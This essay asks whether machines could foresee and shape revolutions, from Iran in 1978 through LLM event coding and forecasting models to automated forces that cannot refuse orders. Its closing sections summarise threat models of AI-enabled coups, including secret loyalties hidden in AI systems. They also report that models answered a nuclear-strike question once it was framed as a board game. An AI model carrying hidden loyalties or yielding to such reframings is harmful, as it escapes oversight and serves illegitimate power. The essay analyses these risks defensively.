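A fully rational machine would have had the same trouble. Suppose that in March 1978 it assigned an 80 per cent probability to the opposition being the kind that splits, and a 10 per cent probability to such an opposition splitting in any given month. After eight months of unity, correct updating would have lowered the first probability only to about 63 per cent.

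The right piece of evidence could have changed the estimate more than months of watching. According to several reports from Iran, the moderates could not risk a deal that Khomeini would denounce. The embassy explained in August that this was partly because Shia clerics gain their standing by winning followers, and moderation wasn't winning any at the time. If such a report was three times as likely when the opposition was going to hold together as when it wasn't, a single one would have lowered the 80 per cent estimate to 57 per cent. The CIA summarised some of these reports without explaining how the Shah's plan could work if they were true.

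The analysts also believed that the Shah would use force if things became serious. This was hard to reconcile with their first belief, since shooting demonstrators would probably unite the opposition. Software that checks beliefs for conflicts might well have detected this, and that is one of the more convincing uses for a machine here.

A machine could not have predicted in 1978 who would rule Iran, because the outcome was still open. *Policy Perception and Misperception* sets out two views. In the first, American pressure on the Shah in September 1978 could have led to a settlement with the moderates that kept the monarchy but shared out its power. In the second, the moderates had too little support among workers, and Khomeini would have pushed them aside anyway. If the first view is right, the outcome depended partly on what Washington did, so better information about Iranians would not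 have been enough to predict it.

Even after the Shah's fall, an observer could easily have misjudged who held power in Iran. In February 1979 Khomeini appointed Mehdi Bazargan, a moderate, as prime minister. Bazargan formally headed the government, but the revolutionary committees and armed guards answered to the clerics. He resigned in November, two days after students seized the American embassy.

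### Programs that imitate a believer

The first attempts to automate political understanding tried to copy how one person thinks. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Robert Abelson and his students began building an "ideology machine" modelled on the beliefs of the conservative senator Barry Goldwater. According to *EP 4.3* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008), the program stored each belief in two parts, such as "Cuba" and "subverts Latin America", with a number for how good or bad each part was. It processed claims such as "Liberals support anti-colonial policies" in a series of steps.

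1. It looked for the claim, or its opposite, among the beliefs it already held.
2. If it found neither, it went through the liberals it knew, such as the politician Adlai Stevenson, looking for matching beliefs. "Stevenson opposes Portugal on Angola" counted as a match.
3. It accepted the claim if at least half of those liberals had a match. If it knew two liberals, Stevenson alone would be enough, but if it knew three, it would need another.

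The program treated a claim as upsetting if, for instance, somebody it rated as good had done something bad. It then tried to deny the claim or explain it away. One method was to search for a villain who controlled the good actor.

Abelson's group compared one of the program's rules with the way human subjects reasoned and found a small difference in the direction they had predicted. This tested whether the program thinks like people, not whether it is right, since a perfect copy of Goldwater would have made all of his mistakes. People in Washington also commonly looked for a hidden villain during the Cold War. According to E-IR's *Iran 1978-1979*, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, feared that people loyal to the Soviet Union would fill the vacuum if Iran fell apart.

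A machine programmed with the beliefs of a student in Tehran might have been more useful to the CIA, because it could have shown analysts how the Shah looked to someone who thought he was an American puppet. To program it, though, someone would first have had to find out what the student believed.

In the early CIA essay *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers*, Clotworthy imagined a "stand-in brain" that would hold a foreign leader's experiences and predict his reactions. He also suggested giving every intelligence report a plus, minus or zero for its effect on a government's stability, so a computer could add up the scores and no report would be overlooked. This might have helped in Iran in 1978, when the warning signs arrived one at a time over many months. However, an analyst who was sure the Shah could restore order whenever he liked would have given the bazaar closures a zero.

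In the late 1970s Jaime Carbonell's program POLITICS added goals. It read a short account of an international event, worked out what plan the move belonged to and what goal the plan served, and then answered questions as a conservative or a liberal American might. Given the sentence "Russia massed troops on the Czech border", it could connect the troops to a plan to invade, and the invasion to the goal of controlling Czechoslovakia. Its advice to the United States depended on whether it ranked containing communism above avoiding war. Carbonell demonstrated the program on examples like this but did not score it against human coders. To apply it to Iran, a programmer would have had to enter Khomeini's goals beforehand, and the CIA was unsure what they were.

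### Who did what to whom

Political scientists have had more success with a narrower task called event coding, which turns each news report into a record of a source, an action and a target. Older programs find the actors and the verb that connects them, and look these up in dictionaries. In newer methods, an LLM reads the report together with a codebook, a set of definitions and rules that experts wrote for human coders.

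*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four LLMs on 1,033 annotated examples. One of them, slightly shortened, is "Salaheddine Sidhoum staged a hunger strike in protest against abuses by Algerian security forces". The model receives the sentence, with Sidhoum marked as the source and the security forces as the target, and chooses one of 15 labels. The right label is "protest". If Sidhoum had only announced a hunger strike, it would be "threaten", and if he had ended one after negotiations, it would be "yield". A program that chose "protest" whenever the words "hunger strike" appeared would get the other two cases wrong.

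The table gives average macro-F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 weights every category equally and penalises both wrong labels and missed cases.

| Method | Conflict or cooperation | Four categories | 15 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs given only the names of the labels | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| LLMs given a detailed codebook | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Older dictionary program | | | 0.46 |
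| Specialised system with hand-written rules | | | 0.82 |

The LLMs were good at telling conflict from cooperation, even without a codebook, but much worse at finer distinctions. The system that beat them on those used hypotheses and a decision tree that people had written for this task.

He and his colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the detailed codebook without changing their wording. On a subset of 312 examples, 21 per cent of the answers changed, but overall accuracy only rose from 61.9 to 62.5 per cent because the new mistakes and new correct answers roughly cancelled out. Such changes may not matter to a researcher counting protests in a country over ten years, but they matter a great deal to someone who needs to know whether a moderate ayatollah has just broken with Khomeini, because the evidence may be a single sentence.

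The models tested were small ones that anyone can download, and the leading systems may well be steadier. The researchers also didn't give human coders the reversed codebook, and people who read hundreds of reports a day make mistakes too.

The larger limitation is that the test supplied the source and the target. Suppose a report says "Merchants closed the Tehran bazaar in protest against the government". A good coder would record a protest by merchants against the government. The record wouldn't show whether they acted out of conviction or fear, or whether Khomeini had told them to.

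A large number of records could still help answer that last question. If the bazaars usually closed soon after Khomeini called for it, but stayed open when Shariat-Madari asked them to close, that would be good evidence that the merchants obeyed Khomeini. A few wrong labels would barely affect the count unless they favoured one cleric. The CIA's analysts spent most of their time on the latest events and were badly placed to do this counting, which a computer does easily.

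### How LLMs describe political figures

An LLM can also describe the actors directly when asked a question such as "Who is this opposition leader?" The answer may depend on who built the model and on the language of the question. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 19 models, 3,991 political figures and the UN's six official languages.

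They used two steps to avoid revealing that they wanted the model's opinion. First they asked the model to describe a person, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets from the National Security Agency. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of Snowden, from very negative to very positive. Claude rated its description of Snowden as neutral.

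Across all the figures, the ratings varied with the language of the question and the developer's region. Models described people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively favourably when asked in English, French or Spanish. When asked in Russian, they gave more favourable descriptions of people sympathetic to Russia or the Soviet Union. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

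Recommendations in the nuclear scenarios also varied with the country the model was advising. In a revolution, the effect could be more direct. If two ministries asked the same model about the same opposition leader, one in English and the other in Arabic, they might get descriptions that supported different decisions about whether to recognise him.

But the study measured how much the models approved of people, not how accurately they described them. Two descriptions can differ in tone but agree about who commands whom. Buyl and colleagues deliberately didn't say which models were neutral, and they doubted that neutrality is possible. They also chose people prominent enough to have a Wikipedia summary in all six languages. A revolution can bring someone to power whom hardly anyone has written about, and a model would have much less information about that person, whatever its leanings. Asking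 a current LLM about Khomeini also can't show how it would have judged him in 1978, because it has learned what happened afterwards.

### Analysts have leanings too

Humans have done no better at this. The CIA review found that in 1978, people who thought the Shah was good for Iran also tended to think that his government was strong and that the United States should support him, while people who thought he was bad for Iran tended to think he was vulnerable. The three beliefs reinforced one another. The few outsiders who said in the early autumn that he might fall were his opponents, so their warnings were easy to dismiss as wishful thinking.

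The review found no clear evidence that analysts changed their judgements to suit official policy. The State Department's intelligence office had more doubts about the Shah than the CIA did, even though it was closer to policymaking.

The Shah's opponents were right about his weakness, but that doesn't prove they read the evidence better. In a passage from an earlier book, attached to the review, Jervis argues that people who turn out to be right are rarely better at judging particular facts. Their expectations happened to fit the situation. Churchill was right about Hitler, for example, although other explanations of German policy in the 1930s fitted the available evidence at least as well. Similarly, a ministry that picked the LLM with the best record in recent revolutions might be picking one whose leanings happened to suit those revolutions and might not suit the next.

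A government can cheaply consult several LLMs. The CIA had only a handful of analysts working on Iran, who seldom talked to outside experts or even to the agency's own economists, and who largely shared the same assumptions. A ministry today could put the same question to American, Chinese and Arab models in Persian, Arabic and English. If the answers differed on what an ayatollah wanted, the ministry would have good reason to look at the evidence again, but matching answers would be less reassuring than they seemed because the models were trained on many of the same texts.

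LLMs could also do some of what the CIA review recommended, which was to set out several interpretations with the evidence for and against each, and to make explicit predictions so that mistakes would show up early. Lebovic (2010), in a review of *Why Intelligence Fails*, describes this as Jervis's hope that the agencies would follow sound social science. Every morning, a model can draft the case that the opposition will hold together, whereas an analyst might hesitate to contradict a colleague who has spent years saying that it will split.

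A machine would still need source material to analyze. In 1978 many of Khomeini's own words were on cassettes that his supporters passed around in Iran, and the CIA had obtained and transcribed one of them. Software could now transcribe and translate hundreds of such tapes in a day, but someone would have to obtain them first.

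## Can a machine foresee how an upheaval will unfold?

Statistical models can pick out countries where an upheaval is more likely than usual, but more than nine in ten of their warnings are false, and they are poor at predicting when an upheaval will start or who will win. This is partly because upheavals are rare, and partly because people who want a government gone often hide it until they see others protest, so some of the best evidence appears only once the upheaval has begun.

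### Why people hide their opposition

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly taking a position you wouldn't take in a secret ballot. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) models each person as weighing the rewards of siding with the stronger party, and the punishment avoided, against losing some self-respect by pretending to support it. In the model, people ignore whether their own choice will bring down the government, because one person's support makes almost no difference.

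A simple version shows how this works. Let *x* be how strongly a person privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of people who publicly support it. Suppose the reward for joining a side equals its share of public support, and the value of honesty equals how close that side is to the person's real view. Supporting the opposition is then worth *S* + *x*, and supporting the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). The person joins the opposition only if

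S > 1 − x

If everyone in a country is at 0.6, they would all vote the government out in a secret ballot. But none of them will speak up until 40 per cent of the others have, so nobody does.

As evidence, Kuran cites how little insiders foresaw of the Russian and Iranian revolutions. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like him would not live to see the revolution in Russia. Three days before the monarchy fell, the British ambassador reported some disorders but "nothing serious". In the spring of 1978, Khomeini privately told his associates that the Shah would suppress the unrest, and that December his aides were still looking for a country to take him when his French visa ran out. If the CIA had bugged his house and fed the recordings to a computer, it would have given the computer more evidence that the revolution would fail.

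Kuran chose these revolutions because they came as surprises, so they don't show how often revolutions are surprising. His account of hindsight is more relevant to machine prediction. Once a government falls, people who had kept quiet start talking about their grievances, and historians can easily use them to explain the collapse. A program trained on those histories would be learning from evidence that nobody had beforehand.

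### Ten people in a square

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown how much can depend on one person. His example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) was a riot among 100 people, but a protest among ten is enough to illustrate the point. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before they will join.

| | Thresholds | Number who protest |
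|---|---|---|
| First crowd | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Second crowd | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

In the first crowd, the person with threshold 0 starts alone, which brings out the person with threshold 1. Those two bring out the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are protesting. In the second crowd, the second person needs to see two protesters and sees only one, so the protest stops there. The average threshold is 4.5 in the first crowd and 4.6 in the second. An observer who knew only the averages would have no reason to expect the crowds to behave differently. Two countries that look the same from outside could differ in the same way.

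The example assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave simulated people a small chance of acting against their thresholds, for instance by joining too early. They drew crowds of 100 from a population with an average threshold of 25. Without the randomness, almost everyone joined the protest in about a quarter of the crowds, and the rest of the protests failed. With it, nearly everyone in every crowd was protesting within 25 rounds, so the outcome was easier to predict even though each person's behaviour was less predictable.

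The same thing happens in the second crowd above. Suppose the first protester returns every day, and each of the two people with threshold 2 has a 5 per cent chance each day of losing their temper and joining anyway. If either joins, everyone else follows. The chance of this is about 10 per cent on any day and about 95 per cent within a month. A forecaster who knew these numbers could predict the full protest with some confidence, but not the day. If the police arrested the first protester after three days, the chance of a full protest would be only about 26 per cent.

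Revolutions may still be hard to predict, even though a country has millions of people, for two reasons. First, Macy and Evtushenko's crowds of ten stayed very hard to predict even with the randomness, and a government's survival may depend on a group about that size, such as the generals who command troops in the capital. Second, Macy and Evtushenko found that when people have only a weak interest in protesting, random behaviour can start protests that would otherwise never have happened, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

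### Which countries are at risk

Forecasters have made the most progress in estimating the risk of an upheaval, which is easier than predicting its date or its winner. The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the CIA. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues published it in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*.

They counted 141 episodes of instability from 1955 to 2003, including civil wars, mass killings by governments, collapses into dictatorship and radical takeovers like Iran's in 1979. They excluded peaceful transitions to democracy. They had usable data from two years before the start of 117 episodes, and compared each country involved with three stable ones from the same region and year.

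After trying many variables, they needed only four:

- the type of regime
- infant mortality compared with the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminated against a minority.

The type of regime mattered most. In partial democracies where hostile factions treated politics as winner-take-all, the odds of instability were more than 30 times those in full autocracies, other things being equal. Neural networks, a form of machine learning, did not do substantially better than this simple model.

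The model correctly classified over 80 per cent of both the unstable and the stable cases. The researchers then tested how well an analyst using the model would have done from 1995 to 2004, setting the weights for each year's forecast from earlier data only. They counted a country as having a warning if its estimated risk was in the highest fifth.

| | Instability two years later | Stayed stable |
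|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 |

The model missed three of the 21 upheavals, but only 18 of its 251 warnings were right, or about 7 per cent. These figures may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data that ran to 2003.

An 80 per cent accurate model should produce this result, as an example with round numbers shows. Suppose three of 160 countries have an upheaval each year, and the model correctly classifies 80 per cent of those countries and 80 per cent of the stable ones. On average, it will correctly warn of 2.4 of the three upheavals and give false warnings for about 31 of the 157 stable countries. Only about two of its 34 warnings will be right. Applying Bayes' rule to missile warnings gave a similar result.

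The warnings are still informative, because a country with a warning was more than 20 times as likely to become unstable as one without. A warning is a good reason for a foreign ministry to hire another analyst for the country, but not to start planning for its government's fall.

The model is much less useful for predicting when instability will begin. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries that entered the top tenth for risk would become unstable within five years, and nearly 70 per cent within ten. Using data from four years before the event instead of two lowered accuracy only to 75 per cent, and using data from one year before raised it only slightly. The model seems to measure conditions that change slowly rather than the events that set off a crisis.

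The Shah's Iran would have been a difficult case. It became a one-party state in 1975 and would presumably have counted as a full autocracy, the regime type with the lowest estimated risk. Full autocracies are more stable on average, but according to Kuran, people also hide their opposition most carefully under them, so a stable dictatorship and one about to collapse can look alike.

Human experts set a low standard for comparison. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), governments relied on them for most of the period after the Second World War, then turned to quantitative models because the experts had failed to predict major events adequately. Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy, reports in its slides that "superforecasters", the top performers in forecasting tournaments, were about as accurate as the Task Force's model. The comparison is rough because superforecasters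 mostly answered questions about particular events with a deadline, while the model ranks whole countries.

### Counting the dead

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, makes more precise forecasts. It predicts how many people will die in armed conflict each month, by country and, for Africa and the Middle East, by squares about 55 kilometres across. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier contest to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a forecast of no change. Even very sophisticated models tended to miss the start of fighting in places that had been peaceful.

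A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat because the monthly death count is usually zero. In the VIEWS data, 87 per cent of monthly figures for countries are zero, as are 99 per cent of those for the smaller squares. An average can also hide a small risk of many deaths, which an aid agency would want to know about. A forecast of 1.2 deaths might mean an 80 per cent chance of one death and a 20 per cent chance of two, or it might mean a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths and a 99 per cent chance of none.

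For the 2023/24 challenge, Hegre and colleagues therefore asked for a range of possible death tolls, with a probability for each. Thirteen teams entered 24 models. Some were very simple, such as one that reused each country's recent death counts and so could not predict a change in trend.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example of VIEWS going wrong, on the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, and a rival model called ShapeFinder predicted that many in each of eight. Only seven squares had more than seven deaths. The VIEWS map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence, which is what a model tends to produce when last year's deaths are its best guide to this year's. The paper presents ShapeFinder as an improvement, and this is a single example, so it doesn't show which system is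 better overall.

### Large language models as forecasters

An LLM can attempt questions that the Task Force's model cannot, such as whether a president will resign by Friday or which general will replace him. It can also read local news in many languages. But it is hard to test fairly because, as with Khomeini, a question about a past revolution may test only its memory. A fair test has to use events that haven't happened yet. The VIEWS challenge tested its own entrants this way, by requiring final forecasts before the forecast period began.

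A good overall score can also mislead. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, where 0 is perfect and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. If upheavals occur in three of 160 countries, a forecaster that gives every country a 2 per cent chance scores about 0.018, which looks excellent even though the forecaster can't tell one country from another. A much better forecaster might give 15 countries a 20 per cent chance each and the rest zero, with all three upheavals occurring among the 15. It would score 0.015, which is only slightly better.

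Upheavals are rare, so it takes a long time to find out which LLM is better at foreseeing them. If there are three a year, an LLM that detects 80 per cent of them will catch, on average, less than one more per year than an LLM that detects 60 per cent, and developers usually replace a model long before such a gap becomes clear. Forecasts about elections and prices can be checked sooner, so an LLM can build up a good record on those. But voters tell pollsters what they want far more freely than people under a dictatorship do, so a good record on elections is weak evidence that an LLM can foresee revolutions.

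### Bangladesh, Syria and Nepal

The VIEWS challenge covered July 2024 to June 2025. Teams had data up to April 2024 and had to submit their forecasts by 23 June. Two governments fell during the forecast period. In July, students in Bangladesh were protesting against quotas for government jobs, and on 5 August the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India. In Syria, rebels launched an offensive in late November and took Damascus on 8 December, ending more than 50 years of rule by the Assad family.

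The challenge counted only deaths in fighting between a state and an organised armed group or another state, so neither case is a fair test of whether the models could foresee a government's fall. Deaths of unarmed demonstrators shot by police normally fall under one-sided violence, a separate category in the data. A model could therefore have predicted the challenge's figure for Bangladesh perfectly without indicating that the government would fall.

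Syria's war did fall within the target, but the number of deaths is a poor guide to whether an army is about to collapse. Soldiers who take off their uniforms and go home don't add to the count, so the end of a regime can cause fewer deaths than a failed offensive. The Task Force's method would not have produced a warning for Syria because it excludes countries already in conflict, and Syria had been at war since 2011.

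Nepal's government fell in September 2025, after the challenge had ended. The authorities blocked most major social media platforms, young people protested, police killed some of them, and the prime minister resigned the next day, less than a week after the ban. A model forecasting two years ahead might have rated Nepal's risk high or low, but it could not have accounted for a ban that nobody had yet announced. Even a daily forecast would have had very little time to be useful.

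### Would more data help?

In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran said that such surprises would disappear if people's preferences were written on their foreheads. A machine with access to private messages, searches and phone locations might come closer to reading those preferences than any secret police force could, and would probably improve estimates of how discontented a country is. Going by Macy and Evtushenko's results, better estimates could be enough to predict whether a large and angry population will eventually mobilise.

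It would help much less with timing, or with the small groups that can decide the outcome. In the ten-person example, a survey that measured each threshold correctly 90 per cent of the time would get all ten right only 35 per cent of the time. Thresholds also change with events. A police shooting might frighten some people into staying at home and anger others enough to go out alone, and they may not know beforehand which they will do. People who know the machine is reading their messages will start to falsify those too.

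Adding sensors also doesn't increase the number of past revolutions a program can learn from. VIEWS gave its contestants about 100 measurements for each country and month, and a modern system could collect thousands. But the Task Force found only 141 episodes of instability in nearly half a century. With so many measurements and so few cases, a program can easily find a pattern that fits every past upheaval by chance and fails on the next one.

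### Forecasts that change the event

Unlike a weather forecast, a political forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because governments and protesters read it and may act on it. According to Hegre and colleagues, organisations such as the UN want early warnings so that they can try to prevent violence or, more realistically, limit the harm. But preventing upheavals would make the forecasts look less accurate. Suppose diplomats acted on all 34 of the yearly warnings in the earlier example and prevented half of the upheavals that would otherwise have followed. The share of warnings followed by an upheaval would drop from about 7 to under 4 per cent, and a minister might cut the system's budget even though it had helped to prevent upheavals. This problem did not affect the Task Force's results for 1995 to 2004, because the researchers ran that test after those years had passed.

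A forecast can also help cause the upheaval it predicts. In Kuran's model, people decide whether to join the opposition according to how much support they expect it to have, so anything that raises that expectation can lead more people to join. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to convince the public that hostility to the government is widespread. A respected forecast that the government will probably fall could have the same effect without violence. If Washington had published such a forecast about the Shah in the autumn of 1978, Iranian officers might have read it as a sign that the United States was abandoning him.

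Keeping the forecast secret would stop it from influencing the public, but would also stop outsiders from checking it. Secrecy is even harder with a public LLM. If millions of people in a tense country ask the same model whether tomorrow's protest will be large, its answer may affect how many of them go.

In such a case, more than one forecast can be correct. If everyone in the second crowd, with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, believes a forecast published that morning, a prediction of one protester brings out only the person with threshold 0, and a prediction of ten brings out all ten. Both forecasts are right, while any number in between brings out one more person than predicted. Bueno de Mesquita's model similarly has one stable outcome in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly won't. Accuracy alone gives a machine no basis for choosing between "one"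 and "ten", but the government and the opposition would each care a great deal about which it published.

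## What is lost when no one can refuse an order?

A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey, and several governments have fallen because soldiers or their officers refused. A fully automated force would obey whoever controlled it unless its makers had trained it to refuse, and even then someone able to retrain it could remove that safeguard. More accurate machines would not solve this problem and might make it worse.

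### Petrograd, Manila and Leipzig

In March 1917 (February in the Russian calendar of the time), strikes and bread protests spread through Petrograd, the Russian capital. The Tsar telegraphed an order to end the unrest, and on 11 March troops fired into the crowds. A training detachment of the Volynsky regiment killed about 40 people in one square. The next morning the same detachment, led by Sergeant Timofei Kirpichnikov, refused to go out again. Its commander was shot dead as he left, and the mutineers marched to the neighbouring barracks to bring out other regiments. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers had joined them, and three days later the Tsar abdicated.

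In Manila in February 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos claimed to have won an election that many Filipinos thought he had stolen. His defence minister and the deputy chief of the armed forces broke with him and shut themselves in two army camps, and huge crowds came to protect them. On 24 February a marine colonel, Braulio Balbas, had guns and mortars trained on one of the camps. His superiors told him to fire, but he stalled by saying he was still positioning his guns. Helicopter crews sent against the same camp landed inside it and changed sides. Marcos also told his chief of staff, on television, not to attack, so disobedience was not the only thing that prevented a massacre. Marcos left the country on 25 February.

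Leipzig in East Germany is a less clear case of refusal. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through the city. The authorities had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen to break up the march, though some militiamen had not reported for duty. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting local party chief, telephoned Berlin for instructions and got no clear answer. The crowd was far larger than expected, and he told his forces to act only in self-defence. Berlin called back after the march had passed. Nobody had openly refused an order to shoot, but a machine programmed to carry out the original plan unless someone cancelled it would have attacked.

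### How often does refusal decide the outcome?

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. The campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones, and defections by the security forces made success much more likely. Chenoweth and Stephan think soldiers find it easier to change sides when the crowd isn't trying to kill them and may include their relatives.

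Part of this link is probably reverse causation, because soldiers also desert governments that are already losing. Kuran's model of hidden opposition would apply to soldiers as well as civilians, so a whole regiment may switch sides in a morning.

Zoltan Barany, in *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016), goes further and treats the army's support as necessary but not sufficient for a revolution to succeed. He looks at how united the army is, whether its soldiers are conscripts, how the generals regard the regime, and what foreign powers are likely to do. Iran fits his argument, since the Shah's last government fell in February 1979 on the day the generals declared the army neutral. In Burma in 1988, the army stayed loyal to military rule, and soldiers killed many protesters.

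A single refusal often achieves nothing. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. A court martial sent him to prison, and other commanders' troops cleared the streets, killing many people.

A calculation shows why Petrograd and Beijing could end so differently. Suppose a ruler needs all ten units in the capital to obey, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. But if the ruler needs only one unit to obey, the chance of getting it is about 89 per cent, even when each unit has an 80 per cent chance of refusing.

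If the ten units were replaced with machines that run the same software and receive the same order, they would probably all obey or all refuse. With a 20 per cent chance of refusal, the ruler who needed all ten would have an 80 per cent chance of getting them, instead of 11 per cent.

### Refusing a nuclear order

Nuclear command already leaves little room for refusal in the lower ranks. An American missile squadron has five underground launch centres and 50 missiles, and two centres are enough to launch them all. If each crew independently had an even chance of refusing, there would still be an 81 per cent chance of launch. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later forced him out.

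Automating the launch crews would therefore remove a weaker check than automating an army that a ruler needs on the streets. The people near the president are in a better position to object than the crews are. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and offer lawful options instead. If a machine took over his job of drawing up and recommending options, it would have to flag an illegal order, or nobody would. Neither Petrov nor Arkhipov is known to have refused an order to launch, though both are often praised for refusing.

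### Rulers who no longer need people

Long before AI, rulers looked for forces that wouldn't refuse orders. In Bahrain in 2011, the monarchy used security forces that included many Sunni recruits from abroad against mostly Shia protesters, and Saudi troops came to support it. These men had fewer ties to the protesters, but they still needed pay and could go home.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence. Even a dictator now needs soldiers to fight, officials to run the state and workers to produce things. If machines could do all of this, a small group could seize power and keep it without persuading many others to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen.

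- A head of state could insist that military and government systems obey him personally instead of the law.
- Someone involved in building an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, which later systems might inherit if it helped to design them.
- A few people, perhaps inside one AI company, could have sole access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at planning, cyberattacks or weapons design.

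The secret loyalty is the hardest case to compare with Petrograd or Manila. A general planning a coup has to sound out other officers, any of whom may betray him, but someone who hides an instruction in a drone fleet's software might need no accomplices.

The argument is strongest for a future in which machines can replace nearly everyone a ruler needs, which they can't do yet. A robot army would still depend on technicians, power stations and spare parts, so some people could still refuse. But a ruler could watch and bribe a few hundred technicians far more easily than 100,000 soldiers. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup may need only a small force if no one else intervenes, so a partly automated army could be dangerous well before a fully automated one exists.

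### Disobedience can also be terrible

Soldiers sometimes ignore orders for bad reasons. In 1931 officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria staged an explosion on a railway, blamed the Chinese and seized the region without permission from Tokyo. In 2012 an American sergeant, Robert Bales, left his base in Afghanistan at night without authority and murdered 16 civilians. In 1857 a rumour that the British were issuing cartridges greased with cow and pig fat, which offended both Hindus and Muslims, helped set off a mutiny in India. Both sides massacred civilians during the mutiny.

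Even a well-meant refusal can be hard to reconcile with democracy. James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, later said that during the American president's last weeks in office in 1974 he had told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual White House orders. Many people find this reassuring, because Nixon was under great strain. It also meant that an unelected official was prepared to overrule the elected president. Officers who start a military coup are often just as sure that they are saving the country.

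A machine could avoid much of this. It wouldn't murder out of rage, and it would have no family to threaten if it refused an unlawful order. Xu went to prison for refusing, and many soldiers who agreed with him must have obeyed because they were afraid. If a government really wanted its forces to reject orders to shoot peaceful demonstrators, a well-designed machine might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts.

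Some developers have already tried to build in this kind of refusal. In January 2026 Anthropic published a statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. The company asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The statement covers Anthropic's general models but not every model it trains for specialised uses. It also doesn't show that the models will behave as intended. In Touchent's experiment, models that had refused a direct question about a nuclear strike answered once the question looked like a board game.

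### Who writes the rules, and who can change them?

A rule such as "obey only the lawful government" is hardest to apply when people dispute who the lawful government is, which is also when it is most needed. On 25 February 1986, both Marcos and his opponent, Corazon Aquino, took the oath as president of the Philippines. Marcos had the official election result, while Aquino had the support of the crowds and much of the army, as well as good evidence of fraud. A robot regiment with that rule would have had to determine which of them to obey. Its designers could have made that choice years earlier by programming it to accept either the election commission's count or the observers' findings.

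The power to change the rules on refusing orders matters at least as much as the power to write them. The Tsar couldn't change the consciences of the Volynsky regiment's soldiers between Sunday and Monday, but whoever controls the updates to an automated regiment might be able to change the rules for every machine at once, in minutes. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties and preventing any one person from controlling the systems a government relies on. A state could also require a court or legislature to consent to any change to the rules on refusal. That would make the system harder for a president to abuse but slower to repair if it began refusing lawful orders in a war.

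The first large dispute over such limits has been between the US government and Anthropic, which would not let the Department of War (the Pentagon) use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk". The ACLU, an American civil liberties group that filed a brief in one of the resulting lawsuits, describes the designation as an attempt to stop anyone from using Anthropic's tools in work for the department. A California court issued a preliminary injunction against the government in March 2026, and by June Anthropic was asking the court for a final judgment without a trial, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026).

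In this dispute, a supplier refused, as Balbas had in Manila, but before anyone had given a particular order. The refusal carries more weight because it applies to every use the contract covers, but it also concentrates the decision in a few executives whom voters can't remove. Tech Justice Law, which sided with neither party, objects in its *Statement* (2026) that Anthropic's limits overlook the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous systems, which still involve people.

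Companies can also drop their own limits on military use of AI. Erskine and Miller record that OpenAI ended its general ban on military uses in January 2024, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Meta kept its public ban on military use of its Llama models but let partners supply a version to American defence agencies under looser terms. In each case, a few people could remove a limit by changing a policy, without having to persuade an army.

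### Decisions that computers should not make

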